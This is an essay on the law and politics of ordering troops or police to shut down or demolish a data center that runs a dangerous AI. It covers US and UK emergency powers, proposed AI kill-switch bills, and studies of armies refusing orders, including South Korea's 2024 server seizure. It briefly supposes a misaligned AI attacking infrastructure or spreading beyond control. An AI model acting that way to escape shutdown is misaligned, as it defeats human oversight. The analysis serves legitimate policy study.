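Army engineers ordered to blow up a privately owned data center in their own country would find it harder to tell whether the order was legal than soldiers ordered to shoot unarmed people who threaten nobody. No statute or emergency could authorize the shooting, so an ordinary soldier can recognize that order as illegal without knowing anything else, but many laws allow officials to destroy property. Article 109 of the American military code makes it a crime to destroy civilian property only if the soldier does so "wrongfully", meaning without legal justification. Whether the engineers would be committing a crime therefore depends on whether somebody above them has the authority to give the order, which they can't determine from the target alone.

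Officials have long destroyed private property in emergencies. In 1849 John Geary, the chief magistrate of San Francisco, had a house blown up to stop a fire from spreading. The owner sued, and the California Supreme Court ruled for Geary in 1853 because the common law excuses destruction needed to prevent a public disaster. A government would make the same argument about a dangerous AI, although the danger would be much harder to see than a fire.

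Even judges disagree about how far a president may go. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The US Supreme Court ruled the seizure unconstitutional by six votes to three. The three dissenting justices thought a president could take over private mills without permission from Congress, so a court would hardly expect a corporal to know that a similar order about a data center was illegal.

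Obeying orders has not always protected troops from liability. In 1804 the Supreme Court made a naval captain, George Little, pay damages for capturing a Danish ship, although he had followed the president's instructions, because those instructions went further than the law allowed. The government now usually takes the place of federal employees in such lawsuits, so the engineers would have less to fear than Little did, but they would still be relying on someone else's reading of the law.

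The order would be much closer to Calley's if the night shift were still in the building. An American military court considered a less extreme danger in *United States v. Cherry*, after a runaway army truck killed two people and injured three. The accused said another soldier had ordered him to keep driving in a congested area with defective brakes. The court thought such an order appeared patently illegal, although nobody had meant to hurt anyone. An order to cut the power to servers that a hospital depended on, without warning its staff, might be patently illegal too.

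Soldiers would also have little excuse for carrying out the demolition if they knew a judge had forbidden it. But courts may be too slow to settle the matter. President Trump sent the National Guard to patrol Washington in August 2025, and in October 2026 a federal appeals court was still hearing arguments about whether the deployment was legal, according to Scripps News' *Appeals court presses Trump administration on legality of DC National Guard deployment* (2026). Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, but the engineers might finish the demolition in an afternoon.

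An order to demolish an evacuated data center therefore probably belongs, at worst, in the middle row of the table, where the law favors obedience. A commander who wanted to delay could still ask for a written legal opinion, and military lawyers might object, as some in South Korea did in December 2024. Soldiers and courts may also disagree about which orders should be refused, which is one reason researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed American troops on the question.

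### Where the authority could come from

The first obstacle in the United States is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The act does not restrict National Guard troops under a governor's command. Government lawyers might argue that soldiers stopping an AI attack are defending the country, which is a military task and so outside the act. That argument would be stronger if the AI had already attacked the power grid than if its developer had merely ignored a shutdown order.

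The Insurrection Act, the main exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, allows the president to send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection. The president can also act without a request if rebellion or "unlawful obstructions, combinations, or assemblages" make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. Congress wrote those words with people in mind. They would cover staff who barricaded a site against a court order, but it is doubtful that they cover a program running against its owner's wishes. A president might still succeed in reading them broadly, because the Supreme Court held in 1827, under an earlier militia law, that the president alone decides whether such an emergency exists. Even then, the Act authorizes the president to deploy troops but does not give them general authority to destroy buildings.

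Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to authorizing the destruction of digital infrastructure. If the president proclaims a war or a threat of war involving the United States, it allows the government to close "any facility or station for wire communication", remove its equipment or take control of it, and pay the owner compensation. For radio stations, a national emergency or public disaster is enough. The fiber-optic cables and switches in a data center could plausibly count as a facility for wire communication. The processors that run an AI model fit that description less easily, and closing a facility is not the same as demolishing it. Another part of section 706 lets the president use the armed forces in wartime to stop people from forcibly obstructing communications, so a company could cite the same section against soldiers sent to destroy its equipment.

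Police officers in the United States can ask a judge for a warrant to search a place and seize evidence or property used in a crime, and they may break doors and locks to carry it out. They can also enter without a warrant if someone's life is in immediate danger. These powers might be enough to seize a server or switch it off. But a warrant requires probable cause of a crime, and if no person intended the harm, it could be unclear which crime to name. A warrant also doesn't allow officers to demolish the building afterwards. An officer who refuses to take part usually risks losing their job rather than going to prison and, unlike a soldier, can resign on the spot.

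Britain has much broader emergency legislation. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The definition covers disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy and to communication systems, so it would apply whether an AI, a hacker or a flood was responsible. The regulations can provide for confiscating or destroying property, with or without compensation, and for deploying the armed forces. Ministers must be satisfied that the need is urgent, that existing law may be insufficient and that the measures are proportionate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

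Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so no one can be sure how smoothly they would work. But a British officer could show the troops a regulation that named the building and authorized its destruction, whereas an American officer would probably have to show them a chain of arguments from several statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. A reluctant captain could question each of those arguments.

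### Shutdown powers proposed in 2026

Officials have already tried to stop AI models with laws meant for something else. In his July 2026 press release on the AI Kill Switch Act, Congressman Ted Lieu wrote that Commerce Department officials had relied, "awkwardly", on an export law to shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, models made by the American AI developer Anthropic, over their hacking abilities. The episode suggests that a government may not need a perfect legal basis, or any troops, when the company cooperates.

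Lieu's bill would create an explicit shutdown power, so officials would not have to rely on export law for one. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a qualifying model, so it would not apply to a criminal group running stolen weights. The bill also calls for preserving forensic records, which is a reason to disable a facility rather than demolish it.

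The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a second American bill, which would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The bill would not help to shut any down. It defines an AI data center as a facility used to develop or operate AI models at scale, or one with a peak load above 20 megawatts that uses either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. Troops ordered to act against "AI data centers" would need a definition like this, though the second half of this one could cover buildings that run no AI.

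British MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that addresses the problem more directly. According to TechRound, the amendment would let the government turn off data centers or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life, and 11 other MPs backed it. The Civil Contingencies Act probably allows this already, but a specific power would still be useful because ministers might have little time to argue about whether the general one applied.

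### Data centers as targets in war

Soldiers learn a separate body of rules for armed conflict, which allows them to destroy buildings that police may not. Under Article 52 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not ratified the protocol but applies nearly the same definition.

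Suppose an enemy army plans its supply convoys on a few racks of servers in a commercial data center, while the other racks serve a bank and a hospital. Those few racks contribute to military action, so the building can become a lawful target if destroying it would actually hamper the convoys. If the army has already moved its software elsewhere, destroying the building would not hamper them, so it is no longer a lawful target.

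Even if a target passes both tests, commanders must not attack if they expect civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, which could mean striking at night, warning the staff or cutting one cable instead of bombing the hall. Lawyers disagree about how to count the loss of the hospital's records. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data is not an "object" that these rules protect. On that view, a commander would have to consider harm to patients caused by the loss of their records, but not the loss of the files themselves.

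These rules apply only in an armed conflict, which means fighting between states, or prolonged violence between a government and an organized armed group or between such groups. Riots and isolated attacks do not qualify. A misaligned AI running in a company's data center is neither a state nor, on any ordinary reading, an armed group, however much damage it does. That would change if another country were using the AI to attack, or if a sizable armed force were fighting to protect it. Otherwise domestic law and human rights law govern the operation. A general could not then justify demolishing a building at home by calling it a military objective. Most soldiers learn about unlawful orders through training in the laws of war, which would be of limited help to the engineers in this case.

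### The lawmakers' video

Since November 2025, Americans have been arguing about whether anyone should remind soldiers of these rules. On November 18, six members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence services appeared in a video about refusing unlawful orders, according to a *Fact Sheet* from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. All six were Democrats. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, told service members that they can refuse illegal orders, and others in the video said that they must. TribLive noted that the six did not identify any order they considered illegal. President Trump called the video "seditious behavior", said such behavior could be punishable by death, and shared a post saying the lawmakers should be hanged.

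Federal prosecutors tried to charge all six, but in February 2026 a grand jury declined to indict them, according to the ABA Journal. Kelly was the only veteran in the group still subject to military law, because he had served long enough to retire from the military (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The Defense Department threatened to recall him to active duty and court-martial him. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead censured him for conduct unbecoming an officer and for harming good order and discipline, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech?* reports. Hegseth also began a review that could have reduced Kelly's retirement rank and pension.

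Kelly sued, and on February 12 a federal judge, Richard Leon, temporarily blocked the Pentagon from disciplining him (Michigan Public, 2026). The government appealed, relying on *Parker v. Levy*, a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the prison sentence of an officer who had publicly urged soldiers to disobey orders to deploy to Vietnam. That officer was on active duty, and the main question on appeal is whether the same reasoning covers a retired one (Reason, 2026). At the hearing on May 7, the three judges disagreed over whether Kelly had ever told troops to disobey lawful orders, and Law360's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al* (2026) expected a split decision. The injunction was still in effect then. Elissa Slotkin, a senator and former CIA officer who is another of the six, wrote a year after the video that the group stood by it (Slotkin, *It's been 1-year since we made a 90-second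 video*, 2026).

The case for the video is that the duty to refuse is useless if soldiers don't know about it. Litman argues in *The 6 Democrats’ Video Is Accurate and Necessary* that the lawmakers only restated what every officer learns early in training and did not tell anyone to disobey the president. On this view, the reminder also protects soldiers, since they would be the ones tried for crimes committed under orders.

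Critics answer that the troops could not have heard the video as neutral. In *30-Year JAG Veteran Schools Democrats for Video Calling for Sedition* (2025), former military lawyer Cully Stimson calls it insubordinate and politically motivated. According to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*, the government argued in court that Kelly's later criticisms of particular military decisions support the inference that he was counseling troops to disobey lawful orders. The worry is reasonable, because if politicians warn of illegal orders without naming any, soldiers may apply the warning to policies they dislike. The presumption that orders are lawful exists largely to prevent this.

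Litman seems right about the law, and nothing in the video's wording encourages anyone to disobey a lawful order. But the slogan leaves out the risk in the top row of the table, that soldiers who wrongly decide an order is illegal can go to prison. This omission matters far more for an order to destroy a data center than for an order to shoot prisoners, because the legality of destroying a data center may depend on how a court reads the Insurrection Act. If opponents of a shutdown broadcast the same reminder while the engineers were on their way, some engineers would probably turn back, even if every sentence of the reminder were true. The government could respond by publishing its legal reasoning or, better, by getting a judge to approve the order first. Troops who had watched the Pentagon try to punish a senator for reciting the rule might trust a judge more.

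## Studies of armies and police ordered against their own citizens

Legal authority does not guarantee that soldiers will obey. The armies of Georgia in 2003, Ecuador in 2005 and Egypt in 2011 refused presidents' orders to put down mass protests, although the law in all three countries allowed the president to use troops in an emergency. Political scientists have compared many such crises to find out why some armies obey and others do not. The orders in these cases were to use force against people, so the findings apply only partly to an order to destroy digital infrastructure.

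### Seven armies that refused and three that obeyed

In *Staying Quartered* (2014), Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham looked for every crisis of the early 21st century in which huge, mostly nonviolent crowds demanded a president's removal, the police could not cope, and the president called on the army. They found ten. The armies of Serbia, Argentina, Georgia, Ukraine, Ecuador, Tunisia and Egypt stayed in their barracks or stood aside, and all seven presidents fell between 8 and 37 days after the protests began. The armies of Bolivia (2003), Iran (2009) and Bahrain (2011) obeyed, but Bolivia's president still lost office.

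From press reports, laws and earlier scholarship, the three researchers then judged whether each of five possible causes of disobedience was present.

| Possible cause | Armies that refused (7) | Armies that obeyed (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Thought that controlling crowds was not their job | 7 | 0 |
| Felt responsible to the people rather than the regime | 6 | 0 |
| Unhappy with pay, budgets or equipment | 5, and 2 partly | 0 |
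| Law forbade the mission, or the president cited no law | 4 | 0 |
| Feared a clash between units | 3 | 0 |

An army's view of its job depended largely on its past experience. Argentina's army had damaged itself in the 1976–1983 dictatorship's "dirty war" against opponents, and it welcomed a later law that kept it out of internal security. Bolivia's army had put down so many protests that its officers regarded the work as customary. Armies' material interests mostly matched their views of their job. Serbian soldiers resented large pay rises for the police, while Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime, had ties to more than 100 companies with estimated revenue of over $12 billion a year.

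The law seems to have given a justification to armies that already wanted to refuse, without compelling the others to obey. Pion-Berlin and colleagues offer two explanations for the three armies that refused lawful orders. The armies may have put their sense of what soldiers are for above the risk of punishment, or they may have bet that the president would lose and that a grateful successor would not punish them. The second explanation fits Feaver's model.

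Conscription made no clear difference to whether armies obeyed, although conscripts might be expected to refuse more often because they come from the same class and age group as the protesters. Two of the three armies that obeyed had conscripts, and Argentina's volunteers refused.

Most of the causes appeared together, so the contrast between the two groups can't show which of them mattered in only ten cases. The researchers say they cannot tell whether all five have to be present. Some of the evidence about what armies believed also comes from the crisis itself. For example, the researchers cite the Egyptian high command's promise not to use force against the people as a sign that it felt responsible to them, but that promise was also part of the refusal the researchers are trying to explain.

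### Forty dictatorships in crisis

In *Mass Protests and the Military*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) studied a larger sample, limited to dictatorships. They found 40 episodes between 1946 and 2014 in which the police and other security forces could not contain a mostly peaceful movement that threatened a ruler. In 19 of them the army attacked the protesters. In 15 it shifted its loyalty, by staying in barracks or backing the opposition, and in six it staged a coup. They counted only the first decision the army made as an institution, not desertions by individual soldiers.

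They also counted how often armies with various characteristics used force. Subtracting their counts from the totals gives the right-hand column below.

| Condition | Armies that used force where it was present | Where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| The military ran the government | 9 of 12 | 10 of 28 |
| The ruler had filled key posts with people from his own ethnic, religious or regional group | 11 of 17 | 8 of 23 |
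| The army had a record of serious human rights abuses | 14 of 25 | 5 of 15 |
| A rival security agency watched or balanced the army | 12 of 28 | 7 of 12 |
| The protesters were diverse and socially similar to the soldiers | 15 of 34 | 4 of 6 |

With only 40 cases, several of these differences could be due to chance. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 4 percent of the time for military governments, 11 percent for loyalist appointments and 20 percent for past abuses, according to Fisher's exact test. The last row provides very little evidence because only six movements lacked a diverse membership.

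Generals defend a ruler when their own safety and income depend on his survival, which explains the first three rows. *The "dictator's endgame"*, a companion article by the same researchers, makes this argument by comparing Burma in 1988, Sudan in 1985 and East Germany in 1989. Officers who have tortured people may face trial under a new government, and officers who owe their posts to sharing the ruler's sect or home region may lose those posts.

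Soldiers' social ties to the crowd also seem to matter in some cases. In 1980 South Korea's ruler, Chun Doo-hwan, sent troops from his home province against protesters in Kwangju, a city in another region, and hundreds died. In 1987 protests spread across the whole country and included much of the middle class, and the army did not attack them. Yet Burma's army fired on a similarly broad movement in 1988.

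Officers who expected the ruler to fall were usually right. Of the 40 rulers, 31 lost office within a year, including 12 of the 19 whose armies had used force. But it is hard to test whether these expectations affected what officers did, because researchers mostly have to reconstruct officers' beliefs after the outcome is known.

### Generals and the soldiers under them

Treating an army as a single decision-maker overlooks the people who pass orders down the chain of command. *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty* (Albrecht and Ohl, 2016) distinguishes commanders from their subordinates in Bahrain, Yemen and Syria during the uprisings that began in 2011. In its framework, soldiers can exit by staying in barracks or going into exile, resist by fighting for the other side or attempting a coup, or remain loyal by using force for the regime.

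In The Washington Post's *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders*, Holger Albrecht summarized research based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and witnesses. At the start of an uprising, when nobody knows how it will end, commanders usually obey because joining the revolt would risk their secure place in the elite. Subordinates have less to lose from a change of regime, and they are the ones who shoot and get shot at. But they have less freedom to act, so they mostly obey as long as their commanders can watch and punish them.

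In Bahrain, nearly everyone obeyed. Members of the ruling family held senior commands and could easily monitor soldiers in such a small country. Albrecht thinks this hierarchy explains more of the soldiers' behavior than religion does, though many people cite religion because the troops were Sunni and most protesters were Shia. He grants that religion may have affected how the soldiers felt.

Yemen's army split when General Ali Mohsen joined the opposition. He had waited until the first, most uncertain days were over. He had reason to think the president's son would soon take over and sideline him. His troops followed him, partly because he paid their salaries directly. In Syria the top commanders stayed loyal, and at first overlapping security services kept the lower ranks obedient. As the war went on, this control weakened, and many junior soldiers joined the rebels or left the country.

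The distinction explains why a few senior defections can do more damage than thousands of junior ones. Syria's army kept its structure despite mass desertion, while Yemen's largely disintegrated after losing entire units. But three countries are a small sample, all from one region and one year, and frightened soldiers may not tell interviewers the truth.

For a data center, this means the sergeant's private doubts would probably matter less than the general's, at least in the first hours. A commander who believed in the order could watch a small demolition team closely, while one who didn't could withdraw the whole unit, including soldiers who would have obeyed.

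### Rival forces and coups

Rulers who fear a coup often create several armed forces that can check one another, a practice called counterbalancing. It can also make the forces less dependable in an uprising. Lutscher (2016), in *The More Fragmented the Better?*, analyzed nonviolent uprisings from 1975 to 2006 and found that defection was least likely where there were around two effective armed organizations, and more likely where there were fewer or many more. Lutscher argues that in a heavily divided system some forces will take the opportunity to change sides, mainly because the forces have trouble acting together.

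Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, similarly found more defection under rulers who had used a broad set of measures against coups. This helps explain why a regime that looks very stable can collapse within weeks. However, simply counting a government's forces may mislead. A study summarized by the Peace Science Digest distinguishes counterbalancing from differentiation, in which a government divides its forces to let them specialize. Bomb disposal teams and cyber units are specialists of this kind and were not necessarily set up to watch the army.

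Neu (2021) argues that coups have different causes from other forms of military disloyalty, although many researchers treat them alike. She analyzed civil resistance campaigns against authoritarian governments from 1950 to 2011. Some dictators come to power with the army's help and then build a civilian party so that they no longer need the army. Their armies are more likely to stage a coup during protests, since they have lost influence but can still act together. Other dictators take personal control of the security services, promote loyalists and favor rival forces. Their armies are also resentful, but they are divided and closely watched, so they are more likely to defect than to seize power.

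Researchers sometimes classify the same army's response differently. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count Egypt in 2011 as a refusal to repress, while Croissant and colleagues count it as a coup because the generals took power. Neu counts Mali in 1991 as a coup, but Croissant and colleagues count it as repression because they record how the army first responded.

The distinction matters for an order against an AI. An army that stays in barracks leaves the system running. Officers who seize power might shut it down themselves, or they might have staged the coup to save it.

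### The size and nonviolence of the crowd

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan made security forces central to the study of protest. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), they compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and argued that nonviolent ones attract wider support and are more likely to win over people who had backed the government. In a later analysis of 80 nonviolent campaigns, they found that major defections by security forces raised the likelihood of success by nearly 60 percent, according to *Interacting with Security Forces*, Nennstiel's (2025) review of the research. Nennstiel adds that some campaigns have succeeded without such defections.

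That figure describes what happens after soldiers defect and doesn't measure how often they do. It may also overstate the effect of defection, because soldiers also abandon governments that already seem to be falling. In an interview with the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, Chenoweth said that the number of protesters matters because it can provoke shifts in loyalty. A large crowd makes it common knowledge that the government is in trouble, much as a broadcast does in Singh's account of coups.

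Whether protesters are violent also affects how soldiers disobey. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) separates types of disloyalty because earlier studies had combined them and got mixed results. Security forces were more likely to shirk, criticize the regime, speak up for the opposition or withdraw their support in nonviolent campaigns, and more likely to desert or switch sides in violent ones. The researchers attribute this to the different consequences soldiers face when shooting unarmed people and when fighting armed rebels.

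Even these categories may be too simple. Pion-Berlin (2022), in *Military Dissent and Protest*, describes research on Latin America in which armies often deployed as ordered but then changed their tactics to reduce the danger to themselves and the protesters. A president might see troops in the streets and not realize for some time that they were avoiding the crowd.

### Police

The comparative studies contain much less evidence about police than about armies because of how researchers choose cases. Governments normally send the police first, and Lotito (2018) notes in *Soldiers and Societies in Revolt* that the police can usually disperse a crowd without help. The army appears only when they fail. Pion-Berlin and colleagues therefore left out Malaysia in 2007, where the police controlled a large protest, and Azerbaijan in 2005, where they put down a small one. Police obeyed orders in both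 cases, so excluding such cases makes police look less reliable than they are.

In Serbia in 2000, President Slobodan Milošević refused to accept that he had lost an election, and hundreds of thousands of people protested in Belgrade. The police had received the pay rises that the soldiers resented, so material interests alone should have kept them loyal. On October 5, they used tear gas outside the federal parliament, but most soon stopped resisting. About 100 current and former soldiers from an elite parachute brigade let protesters take over the parliament and the state television station, while loyal troops stood back.

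The protesters had prepared for this. Nennstiel describes how members of the Serbian resistance used their arrests to talk to officers in police stations and holding cells. Such conversations can correct false claims officers have heard about a movement, such as that foreign agents control it. In Ukraine four years later, some of the pressure on police came from other security forces. Members of the army and the intelligence service who had publicly sided with the people approached police waiting for orders and reminded them that they served the people too.

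Police have less reason than soldiers to think that a domestic order falls outside their job. All seven disobedient armies shared that objection, but it would hardly apply to police, who routinely enter buildings with a warrant and remove computers. Police are also more likely to know the people at the site. An officer in a small town might have a brother who works in the data center, and would still have to live in the town after the operation.

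### How slowly individuals leave

When an army as a whole stays loyal, soldiers who want to leave have to do so on their own. Myanmar's military seized power on February 1, 2021, in a coup that included raids on data centers, and then killed many civilians who resisted. *Soldiers in Myanmar defect after the coup*, a 2022 summary by the Danish Institute for International Studies, reports that over 3,000 soldiers had defected since the coup. That is fewer than ten a day on average, and the army kept fighting without them.

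Memoirs by soldiers who defected in Myanmar describe disgust and shame at an army that was killing its own people, abuse of the lower ranks, and anger at corrupt leaders. Soldiers who left put their own lives and their families' lives at risk. *Soldier Defections in Myanmar*, a DIIS report by Ah Lynn and Helene Maria Kyed, draws on defectors' own accounts. It explains that soldiers became disaffected before they left, and that most left only with support from the wider resistance. Many developed their broader criticism of the military after leaving.

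These accounts come from people who left. They don't cover soldiers who felt the same disgust but stayed, some of whom may have worked slowly or aimed high without anyone recording it. Even so, Myanmar's experience suggests that desertion by individuals is too slow to stop an operation that takes an afternoon. Soldiers who objected to a shutdown would also need somebody to go to. Myanmar's defectors could join an organized resistance, but an engineer who walked away from a data center alone might find no one to help.

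### Madagascar and Iran

Young people in Madagascar began protesting in September 2025 over power and water cuts. On October 11, soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit that handles personnel and logistics, said they would not shoot at protesters and joined them in the capital. President Andry Rajoelina fled, and within days the unit's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, had taken power. Researchers will have to decide how to classify a refusal to repress that became a coup.

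CAPSAT had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009, so other officers had reason to believe that a president could fall once the unit turned against him. That fits Little's theory that soldiers learn what to expect of one another from earlier challenges. The case also shows that a unit doesn't need to be large or elite to start a wider defection.

No major unit of Iran's security forces changed sides in January 2026, even though angry protests that began over the collapse of the currency spread across the country. The forces killed thousands of people. Several of the tested causes favored loyalty. The Revolutionary Guards have a large economic stake in the regime, and one of their commanders said years ago that their main mission was to deal with internal enemies. Guards who have fired on crowds can expect little mercy from a new government. Iran also has a regular army, which gives it roughly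 two effective forces, the number that Lutscher associates with the least defection.

### Which causes apply to an order against machines

More than half of the armies in the 40 crises defected, but that share is not an estimate of how often soldiers would refuse to shut down an AI. Researchers chose these crises because the unrest was already large enough to threaten a ruler. Armies and police carry out many other orders that nobody studies because nothing unusual happens. The soldiers in the studies also had orders to hurt unarmed people, often their own neighbors.

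As the optimists argue, that last difference removes some of the strongest reasons for refusing. Soldiers who demolish an empty building also don't have to fear being tried for a massacre. The size and nonviolence of a crowd wouldn't be factors either, unless people gathered to protect the site. If they did, the soldiers would face the kind of order these studies describe. So a government that wanted the order carried out would have good reason to get the staff out first and act before a crowd formed.

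Conscription is probably irrelevant. It made little difference even against crowds, and conscripts would seldom handle the explosives or the electrical work.

Soldiers' beliefs about what an army is for should also affect how they respond to these orders, though the effect could go either way. Soldiers who see the AI as an attacker would believe they were defending the country, which most armies consider their job. If they think the president is settling a quarrel with a company, the operation would resemble the domestic tasks that armies in Argentina and Ukraine rejected. Lotito argues that an army's doctrine, the rules and understandings with which it prepares for future operations, explains its response to uprisings better than patronage or ethnicity does. Armies developed these doctrines over decades of dealing with their own populations, but they have none for AI, so the first explanation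 troops hear may have an unusually strong effect.

Material interests should also affect how armies respond to orders to destroy an AI, though in a form that these researchers had no reason to test. An army that relied on the AI for its supplies, planning or air defense would be destroying something it needed, so its generals would have an institutional reason to delay, even if they had no sympathy for the company or the machine.

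Expectations about who will win probably carry over most fully, because they concern the government and the other units rather than the target. If officers thought the president would be out of office within a month, or that the AI had already spread too far to stop, they would have little reason to risk their careers. Albrecht and Ohl found that commanders tend to obey while the outcome is uncertain, which favors a government that moves quickly. The armies that abandoned their presidents had days or weeks to see who was likely to win, whereas a commander sent to a data center might have only a few hours.

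Soldiers who disobeyed would also be likely to shirk rather than desert. At an undefended data center they would face no enemy fire, so they would have little reason to desert. They would be more like troops sent against nonviolent protesters, and those troops more often shirk. The closest parallel may be the Latin American armies that deployed but then avoided the crowd. An engineer company could likewise drive to the site, surround it and wait for further instructions, leaving the machines running.

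## Orders to seize servers and cut networks

Orders to seize servers or cut networks are too rare to study by counting cases, as researchers have done with uprisings, but there is enough evidence to trace three recent ones from the leader who gave them to the people told to carry them out. In South Korea, troops went to seize the election commission's servers in December 2024. Myanmar's army had the internet cut nationwide in 2021, and the Taliban's supreme leader did the same in Afghanistan in 2025.

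### The election servers in South Korea

President Yoon Suk Yeol had suspected since 2020 that the Democratic Party owed its election victories to fraud. The one solid fact he could cite came from a 2023 test in which South Korea's intelligence service looked for weaknesses in the National Election Commission's network, with the commission taking part. The Korea Times' *Yoon's election fraud obsession sparks political turmoil* reports that the testers got into the server that held the voter rolls. They could mark people who had not voted as having voted, add voters who did not exist and, the intelligence service said, change results. The commission replied that the weaknesses did not prove that anyone had exploited them. It also said that it had dealt with most of the problems before the general election of April 2024, as the Constitutional Court noted in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*.

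Yoon also gave a reason for using soldiers. Judges lead the commission and decide whether investigators get search warrants, so he said that an ordinary inquiry could not succeed unless the commission cooperated.

*"Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason" Yoon Suk Yeol Sentenced to Life*, in The Asia Business Daily, summarizes a Seoul court's February 2026 judgment. By the court's account, Yoon decided on December 1 to take control of parliament, by force if necessary. He also agreed to a plan to secure and analyze the commission's servers and interrogate its staff, and left the details to his defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun. Kim feared leaks and resistance, so he only hinted to the commanders what their missions would be, though they roughly understood him. The court thought the commanders felt bound as soldiers to obey, while wondering whether any of it would really happen.

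The Defense Intelligence Command normally runs covert operations against North Korea. Noh Sang-won, a retired general who had once led it, was putting together a new "Investigation Unit 2", mostly from its personnel and the defense ministry's investigators. The appointment papers listed about 60 people. The unit's first order was to secure the commission's servers, according to the police findings in The Asia Business Daily's *Police Secure Testimony That 'Prosecutors Also Come to the National Election Commission'*. The Defense Counterintelligence Command was also to send investigators to the commission, and its commander reportedly told them to bring forensic tools for examining computers.

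Yoon declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on December 3, and the first troops to reach the election commission obeyed their orders. About 300 entered its headquarters in Gwacheon, just south of Seoul, and its other sites. According to the commission's statement in The Asia Business Daily's *The Election Commission*, the troops at headquarters took the phones of five night-duty staff, controlled who came in and held the office for about three hours and 20 minutes. Two uniformed colonels from the Intelligence Command went into the computer room and filmed the server that stored the voter rolls. Parliament voted at 1:02 a.m. to demand an end to martial law, and unless the troops had arrived before the declaration, they were still in the building about 45 minutes after the vote.

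The Counterintelligence Command was less obedient. Its commander, Yeo In-hyung, ordered a search and seizure of the servers. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) reports that his legal director, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, and all six other members of her office objected. Yoon said the seizure would violate the constitution and the Martial Law Act. She added that a search needs a specific criminal allegation, and that any evidence found without one would count as illegally collected. This mattered because the whole purpose of the operation was to find evidence.

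The command's investigators did not arrive in time. Police found that they waited near the commission and withdrew after parliament voted. The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways* gives an account from Lee Gi-heon, an opposition member of parliament. Lee said the command had summoned more than 100 investigators and that a superior beat a major who questioned the order and forced him onto a bus. According to Lee, one officer turned back at a highway rest stop, and others passed the time eating instant noodles at a convenience store.

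Lee had a political interest in finding heroic soldiers, and he was passing on cases that other people had brought to him. The police findings support his account of where the investigators were, but not his explanation of why they were there. The investigators had also been ordered to support prosecutors and intelligence officers who were supposedly on their way, so some may have been waiting for them.

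The vote let them go home, and it depended on resistance elsewhere. Special forces needed permission to fly their helicopters over Seoul to parliament. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who had to approve the flight, refused three times, starting at 10:46 p.m., because nobody would tell him clearly what it was for. The helicopters arrived at 11:40, about 40 minutes late, and Won credits the delay with giving enough members time to reach the chamber. Another colonel told his troops not to cross the bridge that led to parliament. The legal director of the Army's 1st Corps said an order to set up a joint command post with the police was illegal, and the corps sent nobody, although other corps did. Semafor's *South Korea's military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) reported that a general who refused to drag lawmakers out of the building later called his refusal insubordination but said the order was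 plainly illegal.

Delaying worked because parliament's vote ended the order before the investigators near the commission ran out of excuses. Without the vote, they would sooner or later have had to go in or refuse openly.

Lee says no server left the building because they stalled. He may be right, because a seizure requires people who can identify the right machine, copy it properly and carry it away. But two obedient colonels were already standing in front of the server with a camera. They could have wrecked it in minutes if those had been their orders, regardless of what the lawyers at the other command thought.

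### The South Korean verdicts

In April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office. According to The Korea Times (2025), it held that suspicions of election fraud did not amount to a real and serious crisis and that the troops had carried out a search and seizure without a warrant. The judges also found that the operation had breached the commission's independence, according to ICONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*.

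In the February 2026 judgment, the Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and it counted the intrusion into the election commission as part of the crime. The defense minister received 30 years, according to Financial News (2026). In May the Supreme Court upheld a separate two-year sentence for Noh, who had obtained secret information about intelligence agents to staff his unit (Financial News, *Supreme Court Upholds Roh Sang-won's Two-Year Prison Sentence*, 2026, which spells his name "Roh"). Yoon's main case was still before the courts in July, The Korea Times (2026) reported.

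Another Seoul court ruled on the field officers in August. Two Intelligence Command officers, accused of taking part in plans to occupy the commission and arrest its staff, got seven years each. The court acquitted a third, Ko Dong-hui, who had been involved in securing the server room. It was not convinced that he had meant to join an insurrection or had known of any unconstitutional purpose, according to Financial News' *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission Group commander, sentenced to 12 years* (2026).

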